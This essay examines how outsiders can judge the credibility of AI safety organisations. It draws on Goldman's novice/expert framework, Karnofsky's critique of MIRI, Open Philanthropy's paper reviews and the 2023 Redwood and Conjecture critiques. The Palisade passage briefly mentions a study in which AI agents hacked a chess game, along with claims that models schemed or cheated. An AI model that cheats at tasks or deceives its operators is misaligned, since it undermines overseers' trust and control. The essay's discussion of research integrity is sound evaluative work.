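# Judging the credibility of AI safety research organisations

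## What credibility means for an AI safety organisation

A safety organisation is any body whose stated purpose includes research on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe. The category includes independent nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned for about two decades that very capable AI could destroy humanity. It also includes outside evaluators such as METR, which tests other organisations' models; government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute; and safety teams inside AI companies, such as Google DeepMind's.

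Most people who have to decide whether to believe these organisations can't check the research themselves. A donor wants to know whether more money would fund useful work. A recruit is about to commit years of a career. A journalist has to decide whether to treat a press release as expert testimony, advocacy or marketing, and an official may have to write rules based on test results that nobody in the ministry could reproduce.

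"Is this organisation credible?" is too blunt a question for any of them. It contains at least four:

- Competence: can its people do the research they have taken on?
- Sincerity: do its leaders believe what they say about the risks, and mean to act on it?
- Fit: does its work follow from what it says?
- Freedom: could its researchers report a result that is unwelcome to the organisation, its funders or its parent company?

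An organisation can be competent, sincere or free to publish without being all three. A company's safety team might consist of excellent researchers who believe the company's warnings but need a manager's approval to publish something that would delay a product. A small nonprofit might be free to publish anything but have nobody who can do the mathematics. Which quality matters depends on the decision. A recruit has to consider whether the organisation is sincere. An official who relies on a test result needs competence and freedom but can almost ignore sincerity, because a cynical laboratory with sound methods and no power to bury its findings would be good enough.

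An organisation's stated view is what it says in public about the risks, the problem and its own purpose. Its research agenda is a written account of the problems it means to work on and why. Its internal agenda is the work to which it actually directs staff, money and computing power, whether or not it publishes that work. Anyone can compare a stated view with a research agenda by reading both. Comparing either with the internal agenda is much harder, because outsiders mostly see what the organisation chooses to release. A poor fit between them doesn't prove that the organisation is insincere. It may lack the money for the work it wants to do, or its leaders may have changed their minds without updating the website.

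### How a layperson can choose between experts

The general problem is much older than AI: Plato's Socrates wondered whether a man could tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form, in which a novice faces two supposed experts who contradict each other and has no opinion of his own that he trusts enough to decide between them. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence the novice might still use: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including formal credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and past track records.

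Arguments are the easiest of these to find in AI safety, where organisations publish many essays. But many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still follow the debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some evidence, though not conclusive, that the first knows more. Goldman warns against reading much into speed and polish, since a well-coached witness has both. The comparison only works if the two sides engage with each other, so an organisation that argues at length against opponents who never reply has not won the debate.

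Expert agreement seems the natural fallback. Its strength as evidence, like that of any other evidence, depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the odds one should assign after seeing the evidence.

Evidence that fits a claim is worth almost nothing if it would have been about as likely to turn up were the claim false. Suppose a donor thinks there is a one in four chance that a nonprofit's research is any good, which is odds of 1 to 3, and a well-known professor then endorses it. If the professor would endorse 60% of good research and 20% of bad research (the numbers are invented), the endorsement is three times as likely when the research is good. The donor's odds therefore triple to 3 to 3, or 50%. If the professor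 would instead endorse 55% of bad research, the ratio would be about 1.1, and the donor would move only from 25% to roughly 27%.

Now a second professor signs as well. Write *H* for "the research is good", and *X* and *Y* for the two endorsements. The ratio for both together, following Goldman, is

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

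If the second professor signs whatever the first one signs, both probabilities in the right-hand fraction are 1, so the fraction is 1 and the donor's estimate stays at 50%. The estimate also stays at 50% if the second professor follows the first 40% of the time, regardless of the quality of the research. The second signature should raise the estimate only if the second professor is more likely to follow the first when the research is good than when it is bad. If those probabilities were 90% and 60%, the fraction would be 1.5 and the estimate would rise to 60%.

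AI safety is a small field, which makes independent endorsements hard to find. Few outsiders are qualified to judge the research, and many of the qualified insiders know one another, read the same forums and have worked for the same handful of employers. Goldman points out that even when two experts have no direct influence on each other, it is extremely common for some third person to have shaped the views of both. Ten endorsements from such a group may be worth only two or three independent ones. Goldman still sees some value in agreement, and thinks that scientists who can be expected to criticise one another deserve a presumption of partial independence. A donor should therefore prefer endorsers who regularly and sharply criticise other people's papers.

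Credentials have the same weakness because, on Goldman's account, they are another form of agreement, in which established authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods and facts those authorities consider fundamental. In AI safety, it is not obvious who the authorities are. A doctorate in machine learning certifies that someone can build and study models, but it is disputed whether it certifies any judgement about machines far more capable than people.

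A novice can often find out easily what interests an expert has. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A favourable conclusion in a company-sponsored study therefore provides little new information, although the gap does not by itself prove distortion, since companies may sponsor the drugs that look promising. In AI safety nearly everyone has an interest. Company teams are paid by the firm whose models they assess, while nonprofits raise money based on the danger they describe. Goldman thought a bias that runs through a whole field was the more serious problem. Researchers might, for instance, habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders to protect their funding, and asking a colleague for a second opinion would not protect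 against that.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. He gives the example of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, which only a specialist can predict now but any passer-by will be able to confirm on the day. Some claims by safety organisations can be checked in this way, such as a forecast of what next year's models will be able to do. But the claims that matter most to a donor, that advanced AI could end human life or that a certain line of research would prevent it, can't be checked in time for the answer to be useful. For those, a donor can only look at an organisation's record on related questions and guess how far its skill carries over.

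### The critique of the Singularity Institute

The question came into AI safety through charity evaluation. GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities to donors, kept getting requests to assess the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. In a February 2011 interview, GiveWell (2011) told the Institute that many impressive people had loose connections with it but few explicitly endorsed its mission and its ability to carry it out. The Institute's representatives named the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas and had found none.

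On 11 May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, published an assessment titled *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky 2012) on LessWrong, a forum that many of the Institute's supporters read. He noted that GiveWell stood behind the decision not to recommend the Institute but that the arguments were his alone, a distinction that matters when judging what an organisation believes.

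There are broadly two ways to choose between experts, according to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later response to Goldman's approach. One can try to settle the issue oneself, which it calls extremely unpromising for a novice, or one can assess the people. Karnofsky (2012) did both. On the issue itself he had three objections to the Institute's plan, which was to work out a theory of "Friendly" goals before anyone built a machine vastly more intelligent than humans:

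- Even a machine with carefully designed "Friendly" goals would be extraordinarily dangerous, because nobody could test the theory before betting the world on it.
- The Institute had neglected the difference between an "agent", which acts to maximise something, and a "tool", which like Google Maps works out an answer and displays it for a person to use or ignore.
- Its picture of the future depended on many specific assumptions all being true.

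Karnofsky then asked whether the Institute was an organisation worth betting on. It had produced a great deal of argument, but he could find no clear reply in it to any of his three objections. It lacked impressive endorsements. Its supporters pointed him to Thiel and to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had seen no statement on record from either man agreeing with the Institute's specific views, and he gathered from their talks that they disagreed. It had passed up chances to test itself, such as aiming for achievements that outsiders would recognise, and its published plans contained few goals by which anyone could hold it to account. Its staff and supporters seemed to think themselves unusually rational without much to show for it. In 2009 it suffered a theft of $118,803, when its whole budget for the year was $541,080.

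One of Karnofsky's complaints was that the Institute's activities did not seem to fit its goals. It wanted to build Friendly AI, or at least to develop the theory for others to use. Yet it seemed to spend most of its time on forum posts and "rationality training", and its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, appeared to be busy writing popular books, judging by the strategic plan. The Institute also seemed to publish little for the size of its staff. Karnofsky inferred all this from public material, so anyone could check it, but that material could not establish how the staff spent their time.

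Karnofsky accused no one of bad faith and credited many people around the Institute with a "sincere wish" to help the world. On the four questions, his answers were roughly yes for sincerity and no for both competence and fit, while freedom was hardly at issue. He also didn't accept high stakes as a substitute for competence. Supporters had told him that the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He thought this reasoning was invalid and noted that the Institute's own leading figures rejected it too.

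These criticisms were evidently common knowledge among insiders but had not reached everyone the Institute was asking for money. In the comments under a repost of the organisational half, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, one reader thought the points had been circulating quietly for a long time and could hardly have persuaded anybody. Another had found them very persuasive, and had often heard on the same forum that giving to the Institute was a good idea.

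### The reply and the revision

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft before publication and told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past organisational competence, or incorrect in ways the Institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky counted this in the Institute's favour. That is fair, since an evasive organisation would have been less likely to concede this much, but one would also expect a new director to be candid about past failures if he wasn't there for most of them.

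In his full reply to the critique, Muehlhauser said the Institute lacked endorsements partly because it had not tried very hard to get them. He said two former employees had committed the theft, the Institute had won judgments against both, and at least three staff members now checked the accounts. When he took over and telephoned the Institute's advisors, he said, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. On the tool and agent question, he relied on Yudkowsky, who had answered that tools have hidden dangers of their own and that making either kind of system safe requires the same kind of specialist.

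Muehlhauser had a real defence against the charge that the Institute's activities did not match its goals. He argued that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough able people who cared about the problem. The Institute had neither, so it had spent its time building a movement that might supply both. If he was right, the activities did follow from the Institute's stated view, and critics had missed the intermediate step.

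Karnofsky replied that a broader mission sets a higher bar, a point relevant to any organisation that defends itself this way. If an organisation promises one specific theory, outsiders can check whether it delivers and compare it with identifiable rivals. An organisation that promises to reduce AI risk by whatever means seem best can reconcile almost any activity with its purpose, so donors have little to go on except confidence in the people. Muehlhauser's defence therefore weakened the charge of poor fit but made the question of competence more pressing, and he had already made concessions about competence.

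Four years later Karnofsky was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and had changed his mind about much of this. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said he now took the risks from advanced AI seriously, thought better of the effective altruism community (people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of them worried about AI), and put less weight on feedback loops. He still thought it powerful and desirable to try something, see how it goes and adjust. But he no longer wrote off projects without such loops, because he had learned of enough people in the history of philanthropy who achieved a great deal mainly by reasoning.

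The most useful part is Karnofsky's account of why experts had not endorsed the Institute. In 2012 he had assumed that an important topic must have experts, and that if they weren't endorsing the Institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to write down. After moving to San Francisco, he met people who worked in machine learning and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. When Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 with a message much like the Institute's, he expected the field to ignore or pan it. Instead it got a great deal of favourable attention, and the criticisms he saw did not persuade him. He concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on these risks.

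That changes the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented figures again, that in 2012 he had put the chance of expert silence at 90% if the Institute's arguments were bad and 20% if they were good. Silence would have counted against the Institute by a factor of 4.5. Once he learned that hardly any experts had looked at the arguments, he would have had to raise the 20% to something like 80%, which reduces the factor to about 1.1. The same correction applies to Tallinn's tour of the Bay Area. If few people had thought about the arguments, his failure to find a good rebuttal was only weak evidence for them.

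The organisational criticisms held up better. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, the longer personal account behind the 2016 post, Karnofsky credits MIRI with operational improvements that addressed some of them, particularly the lack of focus. He is in effect saying that MIRI had changed, so the original complaints still stand as a description of the organisation in 2012.

Karnofsky's own position had also changed since 2012, when he wrote as a sceptic from outside. By 2016 he regarded effective altruists as the nearest thing his organisation had to a peer group, and he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague who had come from Bostrom's institute at Oxford and had much closer ties to that community. In his longer account he mentions the house and calls his changing social circle a relatively minor factor in his change of mind. He may be right, since he disclosed this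 unprompted and others can check how *Superintelligence* was received. Still, a reader who wants independent opinions should give his 2016 approval somewhat less weight than if he had written the same words in 2012. Evaluators also had more than acquaintance to go on, even without a recognised field of experts. They could assess the quality of particular papers, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI's in 2016.

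## Expert review of the published research

Open Philanthropy had trouble finding anyone to judge MIRI's work, which did not fit neatly into any academic subfield. So it created its own review process when deciding on a grant in 2016.

### The 2016 review of MIRI

MIRI sent in five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Three were finished papers and one was a draft. The fifth was a result on "logical induction" that MIRI had not yet written up and asked the funder to keep confidential. All five came from Agent Foundations, the highly theoretical research agenda that had been MIRI's main work since 2013.

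Open Philanthropy gave each of the four written papers to two of its four technical advisors: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. It also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Three papers got two outside reviews each, and the fourth got one because people with the right background were hard to find. That makes seven reviews from eight reviewers, and Open Philanthropy does not explain the discrepancy. No outsider reviewed the fifth result. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, heard MIRI present it and wrote their own reviews.

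Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand what the agenda had to do with making advanced AI safer, and talked at length with MIRI's staff. When all the reviews were in, the advisors met for a day with Dewey, Holden Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation.

The reviewers thought the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", a paper about software that checks mathematical proofs. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. The draft "Optimal Predictors" got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy summed up the advisors' discussion by comparing everything they had reviewed to one to three years' output from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student". The advisors added that a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

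Readers remembered the comparison to a graduate student, and some of MIRI's donors thought it unfair. One argued that the hard part of a new field is often stating the problem precisely, after which the solution may be easy and look easy. The reviewers also saw only five recent results, mostly by newer staff, so their comparison is not a basis for weighing the $1.65 million MIRI spent in 2015 against one student's stipend. Open Philanthropy had asked for this selection because it wanted to know what an additional hire would contribute, and to avoid older papers that Christiano might have worked on.

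The advisors were harsher on relevance. They generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks, although some thought it could help. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. That condition looks much more likely to hold now than it did in 2016.

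Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. The size of the grant does not measure the quality of the research, since Open Philanthropy said it remained unconvinced of the research's value. It made the grant partly because it was unsure of its own assessment and thought that MIRI brought new people and unusual ideas into the field. It also credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI systems the right goals years before most people had heard of it. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy thought any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and chose the one it felt would best signal its attitude.

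Outsiders can check some of this. Open Philanthropy published the outside reviews of the three finished papers and reviews by three of the four advisors, all anonymised. But on relevance, the question Dewey spent 100 hours on, it gave only its conclusion and left the detailed reasoning for a later write-up. A donor who wanted to know why the agenda seemed unpromising had to piece the answer together from remarks in the paper reviews.

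### Soares's forecasts

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, answered the reviewers point by point. Nate Soares was MIRI's executive director, and his document includes an email exchange with Beckstead from before the papers went out. Beckstead explained that the outside reviewers would judge whether the arguments were reasonable and the results new, difficult and significant. The advisors would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI. This was a sensible division of labour, since a professor can find an error in a proof without having a view on the risk from AI.

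Beckstead then asked Soares to predict the reviewers' verdicts. Few reviews of any kind include this step, though it takes only one email and makes it harder for the organisation to dismiss the reviewers as unqualified afterwards.

| Paper | Forecast for outside reviewers (bad / meh / good) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence", then called "Uniform Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | One outsider liked the general area but not the particular problem; the other was not very impressed |
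| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 35% / 57% / 8% | One outsider found gaps in the main proof; the other thought it added very little |
| "Optimal Predictors" (draft) | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% / 65% / 10% | Technically impressive, though practical uses were hard to predict |

Soares was right about the general picture: he expected lukewarm reviews and mostly got them. He did less well on the individual papers. The one that impressed was the one on proof-checking software, to which he had given a 10% chance of a good review, lower than for "Optimal Predictors" or "Inductive Coherence". One can score him roughly by multiplying together the probabilities he gave to the verdicts that came in. Five outside reviews are public. If the two on "Inductive Coherence" count as meh, the two on "Asymptotic Convergence"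 as bad and the one on the proof-checking paper as good, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.1, or about 0.0044. Somebody who knew nothing and gave every verdict one chance in three would have scored 0.0041. (If the milder review of "Asymptotic Convergence" counts as meh, Soares does somewhat better.)

He also forecast the advisors' views before anyone had read the papers. He gave a 45% chance that they would call "Inductive Coherence" good progress on MIRI's own terms, but only a 20% chance that they would think it important for AI risk. For the proof-checking paper, the figures were 50% and 15%. So he thought the advisors would probably doubt the work's relevance, even where they thought it did what MIRI wanted.

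Soares wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if the reviewers found serious technical flaws. An outside reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" then reported several problems in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem depended on. The reviewer concluded that the validity of the results could not be established, but suspected that somebody could repair the proof with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor wrote a note clarifying two of the disputed steps, and MIRI updated the paper. Soares did not mention in his reply another of the reviewer's objections, that the proof treated a random quantity as if it were fixed, although the reviewer had suggested a remedy.

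MIRI responded well to a specific complaint, accepting most of it and correcting the paper in public. The episode also shows that outside review can catch gaps an organisation misses. MIRI had named this paper among its most noteworthy recent results, and its director was confident of the mathematics, but it was an outsider who noticed that important steps were missing.

### What unimpressed reviewers can show

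Alongside Soares's forecasts, MIRI predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If this is right, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the reviews provided Open Philanthropy with almost no evidence about MIRI's progress, despite taking a great deal of expert time.

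Soares's forecasts limit how much the reviews could count against MIRI. He believed that the progress was real, so his forecasts are a rough guide to how reviewers would respond to real progress. For "Inductive Coherence" he put the chance of a bad or meh review at 80%. Even if a paper without real progress were certain to get such a review, the review would be 0.8 times as likely with progress as without it. A donor who initially put the chance of real progress at 50% should therefore go no lower than 44% after one such review, or 39% after two if the reviewers judged independently. For "Asymptotic Convergence" Soares's figure was 92%, so one such review could lower the donor's estimate only from 50% to 48%.

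This limit has an obvious weakness, because it relies on a claim by the organisation under review. A group that has achieved nothing has at least as much reason to predict bad reviews as a group that is ahead of its time, so a correct prediction does little to distinguish them. If reviewers are in fact much better at judging research than Soares thought, and are unimpressed by 40% of real progress and 90% of everything else, the ratio is 0.44 and the donor's estimate falls from 50% to 31%.

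The proof-checking paper is some evidence that the reviewers were better than Soares thought. He gave it little chance, but its reviewer admired it, so at least one outsider saw merit in MIRI's work without long instruction. MIRI's defenders could answer that this was the most conventional of the papers. It had appeared at an academic conference on theorem proving, and a specialist would recognise good work of a familiar kind. That is a fair reply, but it narrows the excuse to a claim that outsiders can't judge the less conventional parts of MIRI's work.

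Yudkowsky went further than Soares. In an email that MIRI shared with the funder before the reviews, he argued that techniques for a safe AI will probably have very simple cores, and that reviewers who haven't struggled with the problem for years will think they could have come up with the techniques themselves. He wrote that where MIRI's solution looks hard, MIRI is flailing around. This may well be true of some deep ideas, but it is a hopeless guide to reading reviews. It would make an unimpressed reviewer a mildly good sign and the one admired paper a slightly bad one, so nobody could use expert opinion to find out that such a research programme had failed.

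Beckstead had anticipated the problem and told Soares that he would welcome hearing that the exercise was a waste of time, if Soares could say what to do instead. In the end, Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having. Soares hoped that judgement would get easier as MIRI built up a record of solving problems or failing to.

Reviewers can underestimate how difficult a result was and still be right that it has little bearing on the systems people will build. Soares didn't dispute that practical AI systems would rely on heuristics rather than formal proofs. A review of five papers couldn't settle what he saw as the real disagreement, which was about how hard it would be to make an AI smarter than humans safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

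### Who the reviewers were

Several of the people involved had reasons to judge MIRI leniently. Christiano had written a paper with its researchers the year before, and Dewey had also worked with it. Open Philanthropy regarded MIRI as close to its own values, and its staff said conversations with MIRI had helped draw the funder's attention to AI risk. These ties make their unfavourable verdict more significant than the same verdict from reviewers with no connection to MIRI. If Dewey remained unpersuaded after 100 hours, MIRI would have trouble persuading a sceptical professor who spent only an afternoon on its work.

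Other ties worked against MIRI. The funder and its advisors shared an intuition that safety research works best in close contact with the latest machine learning, which MIRI hardly used. Amodei and Olah later helped to found Anthropic, a company built around that idea. People who have committed their careers to one approach tend to find the alternatives unpromising, even when they are honest. Of the four advisors, Christiano had thought about these problems the longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand it better than the others did, but he might also have liked the people. Readers can't tell from the published reviews which explanation is right.

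### The 2017 renewal

The following year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The total was higher than the $3 million over two years that Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016, and the renewal came sooner than the funder had expected.

Open Philanthropy's main reason for the large grant to MIRI was a machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction, a result that no outsider had assessed the year before. The researcher was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding both by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors and in machine learning generally. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. The other reason, which had little to do with MIRI, was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several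 more grants in AI safety and worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

The funder said that the balance of its advisors' opinions still left it sceptical, but that there was now a more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder that makes many risky grants can reasonably pay for such a chance, but a recruit might want better odds because they have only one career.

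If MIRI was right that its work seldom impressed people, a rave review was surprising and therefore informative. Suppose a well-qualified reader would be this enthusiastic about 30% of really valuable research and 5% of the rest (invented figures again). One such review then multiplies the odds that the research is really valuable by six, assuming the funder asked only one person. If it asked ten and reported that at least one was enthusiastic, the ratio drops to about 2.4, because ten readers will often include an enthusiast even when the research is poor. If a donor learned that *exactly* one of the ten was enthusiastic, the ratio would be about 0.4, which would count against MIRI.

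This is a selection effect, in which the evidence one sees is not a fair sample of the evidence that exists. It isn't an accusation against Open Philanthropy, whose earlier reviewers had mostly read other papers and so don't simply count as nine failures. But the funder didn't state how many people it had consulted about logical induction, so nobody else can estimate the size of the effect. It also didn't publish the review, and told a reader who asked that it lacked permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. Open Philanthropy therefore gave the public many pages of argument and a dozen named or numbered reviewers for a $500,000 grant, but only a few paragraphs for a grant of $3.75 million.

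### The 2023 forum critiques

Six years later, two people writing under the name Omega tried to review whole organisations from outside. On the Effective Altruism Forum, they published critiques of Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021, and Conjecture, a London start-up of about the same age. They described themselves as a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They chose organisations with more than $10 million a year in funding and little outside evaluation. They said they did so because newcomers were applying to work at well-known organisations while criticisms of those organisations circulated only in private.

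They graded organisations on their research output, research agenda, research team, strategy and governance, and working culture. This was much broader than the MIRI review but took less time. Omega estimated that they spent 50 hours or more between them on the Redwood critique, about half of what Dewey alone spent on one research agenda.

The reviewers used academia as the standard for judging research output. They didn't claim that university research on AI safety was always the most original, but they thought it had strong standards of rigour. They were impressed by one Redwood paper, on how a language model carries out a particular task, but judged it no better than two others, one mainly by two independent researchers and one by two doctoral students. They admitted to picking the best work from academia and independent research, and defended this on the grounds that they had picked Redwood's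 best as well. The comparison is still lopsided, because the best papers from hundreds of researchers will usually beat the best from ten, even if the ten are just as good on average.

The critics also noted that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group that received about $3 million a year, and they did not think Redwood's output was 3.5 times as good. That multiple seems to include the third of Redwood's grant that paid for other organisations' office space. It falls to about 2.2 if only the roughly $6.6 million for Redwood's own operations is counted. The critics acknowledged that Redwood looked better by headcount, since each group had roughly ten people working on catastrophic risks. Universities are cheap partly because they pay junior researchers $40,000 to $50,000 a year, compared with $150,000 or more at Redwood. That difference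 should matter to funders, but it doesn't help a recruit judge whether the research is sound.

The reviewers judged Conjecture by what they considered a lower standard, that of an academic workshop paper, and thought that all of its public research combined would not meet it. They complained that its posts had unclear hypotheses, stated speculative ideas with great confidence and seemed to use cherry-picked evidence.

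Redwood read a draft of the critique and sent corrections. Steinhardt, one of the four advisors in the MIRI review and by then an advisor to Redwood, gave the most substantial public defence of Redwood. He argued that the critics' method would make any ambitious programme look bad, especially early on. He said that when an ambitious project fails, someone can always explain afterwards why it was bound to, and that people had given him the same warnings about some of his most successful work. He agreed that Redwood had been too slow to see that its approaches weren't working, but he thought it had chosen an interesting problem. The critics replied that they had never meant to deny that the problem was interesting.

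In this project, Redwood tried to train a language model never to produce text in which somebody got hurt. Its staff wrote afterwards that they "fell well short of that target". NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences, accepted the paper anyway, and Steinhardt pointed out that this made the project a success by academic standards. Conferences should publish careful work that didn't reach its goal, but a donor who only counted accepted papers would have considered the project a success, and would have learned more from Redwood's own account.

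Conjecture's executives called the critique a hit piece and refused to answer it line by line. They said they could not answer it properly because it dealt with outdated strategies and relied on private conversations whose details the critics had obscured. They added that they had already publicly admitted their research output was weak. They offered to debate anyone and proposed a standard questionnaire for all AI organisations. The critics replied that more than 90% of the piece rested on public information and their own impressions. They removed a few details and softened the tone, but stood by most of it.

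One alignment researcher objected that Conjecture had labelled most of its posts as preliminary, and that it was pursuing "hits-based" research, which accepts many failures in return for an occasional large success. On that view, weak results prove little, as with MIRI, because they are likely whether or not the approach is any good. Conjecture's critics, unlike MIRI's reviewers, had an answer. They calculated that $10 million pays for about 33 years of one researcher's work at a generous $300,000 a year, and argued that a good team that fails for that long should at least fail in ways that teach other people something. That standard seems right to me for a funder, though it is harsh on an organisation that has existed for 18 months.

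The critics' anonymity caused a separate argument. *against anonymous hit pieces*, a post written in response, called on them to disclose their funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. It accepted that anonymity can be useful for whistleblowing, but argued that it gives people who urge an organisation to stop hiring an obvious opportunity for abuse. The critics had said that disclosing their names would be professionally unwise and that their arguments stood without them. This is mostly true of their views on published papers, which anybody can read, but where they relied on private conversations, readers have to trust two people they can't identify.

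Academic standards may also be getting harder to apply. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI companies increasingly do the work of making their models safe, work that universities once led. A professor can still judge whether a company's paper is rigorous, but may have no access to the model it describes.

### Checking a single paper

Checking one result takes less work than assessing the whole organisation. The main difficulty is that a badly flawed paper can look much like a good one. The critics of Conjecture cited an example from 2019, when its future chief executive, then an undergraduate, announced that he had reproduced GPT-2, a language model made by OpenAI. His largest model was weaker than the smallest in the GPT-2 series. He later explained publicly that his code for measuring its performance was faulty, that he had mixed training data with test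 data, and that he had tested the model only halfway through training. A reader would have needed the code, the data and the training records, not just an announcement, to find those mistakes.

*High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade* (Volkov, 2025) describes how one safety organisation keeps such records. Palisade Research builds demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers and the public. Dmitrii Volkov, who leads its research, said that many AI papers are published without code or data, and that authors commonly publish transcripts of only some of their runs. These omissions matter a good deal when researchers claim that an AI system schemed or cheated, because someone who runs a model a thousand times can usually find one alarming transcript.

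His example was a study in which AI agents hacked a chess game. An outside company's software records every exchange with the model, so Palisade's staff can't later change what the model wrote. They store all the experimental data in the same repository as the code, and the paper includes only what is in the repository. A server rebuilds the charts and the paper from those files, so a researcher can't quietly change a number on a laptop. If a chart shows 13%, a colleague can trace the figure back to the scores that produced it, whether a person or another AI model gave them, and then to the original transcripts.

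This makes it much harder to invent or lose data, but it doesn't make the experiment a good one. The records can prove that a model took a certain action in 13% of runs, but they can't establish whether the instructions nudged it into doing so or whether "hacking" is a fair description. Tracing a number is also different from replication, in which somebody else repeats the experiment to see whether they get the same result. Replication tests more, since it can expose a result that depended on an accident of the original set-up. It also requires access to the same model, which its maker may since have altered or withdrawn.

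After Palisade published one of its findings, a thread attacking the work spread widely on Twitter and accused people of parroting extraordinary claims. Volkov says Palisade contacted the thread's author and showed them the data from its records, and that the author agreed Palisade was right and retracted the claim. A critic who has just won a large audience has good reason not to back down, so the retraction is decent evidence that the data supported the finding. But Volkov told the story in a talk about how solid Palisade's methods are, where he was unlikely to mention a dispute that had ended badly. He also did not name the critic, so nobody else can ask the critic what the data showed.

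## Stated priorities compared with the body of published work

Reviewing individual papers can show that an organisation does sound work, but not that it works on the problems it calls most urgent. To judge that, outsiders usually compare its stated priorities with its research portfolio, meaning all of its research sorted by topic, though in practice they have only the published part. This comparison takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it can easily give the wrong answer.

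### How the comparison works

The evaluator starts by collecting the organisation's stated priorities from sources such as its research agenda, its leaders' essays or, for a company, its safety framework. A safety framework is the company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Papers take months or years to produce, so an evaluator should compare the papers of 2025 with what the organisation said in 2023 or 2024. An organisation may also rewrite its priorities to describe what it has already published, in which case comparing its papers with the rewritten version will always show a match.

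The evaluator then works out what research to expect from those priorities, which is the step that takes the most judgement. A company that says it fears its models will deceive their operators might publish papers on detecting lies, or it might publish on reading a model's internal workings if its researchers think that is the best route. It is best to write the expectations down before looking at any papers, because afterwards it is easy to invent a theory under which all of the papers fit the priorities, or none of them do.

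The evaluator next sorts the publications by topic, which means deciding whether blog posts count, where to put a paper that belongs under two topics, and how to divide credit for joint work. The evaluator can then compare each topic's share of the papers with its place among the stated priorities.

Suppose a laboratory says that detecting deception is its top priority. It publishes 40 papers while its staff do 100 researcher-years of work. These numbers are invented.

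| Topic | Papers | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting deception | 6 (15%) | 60 (60%) |
| Bias | 24 (60%) | 18 (18%) |
| Resistance to attacks | 10 (25%) | 22 (22%) |

The laboratory talks about deception but publishes mostly on bias. Even so, its staff spend more time on deception than on everything else combined. A deception paper takes ten researcher-years, perhaps because the team has to train a special model for each experiment, while a bias paper takes nine months.

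Outsiders can count an organisation's papers but rarely know how much staff time each one took. Weighting each paper by its number of authors gives a somewhat better estimate of how that time was divided. If the deception papers average 20 authors, the bias papers four and the rest five, then deception's share rises from 15% of papers to 45% of the weighted total. Author lists are still a rough guide to effort, since one author may have spent a year on a paper and another an afternoon.

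### What companies and universities publish

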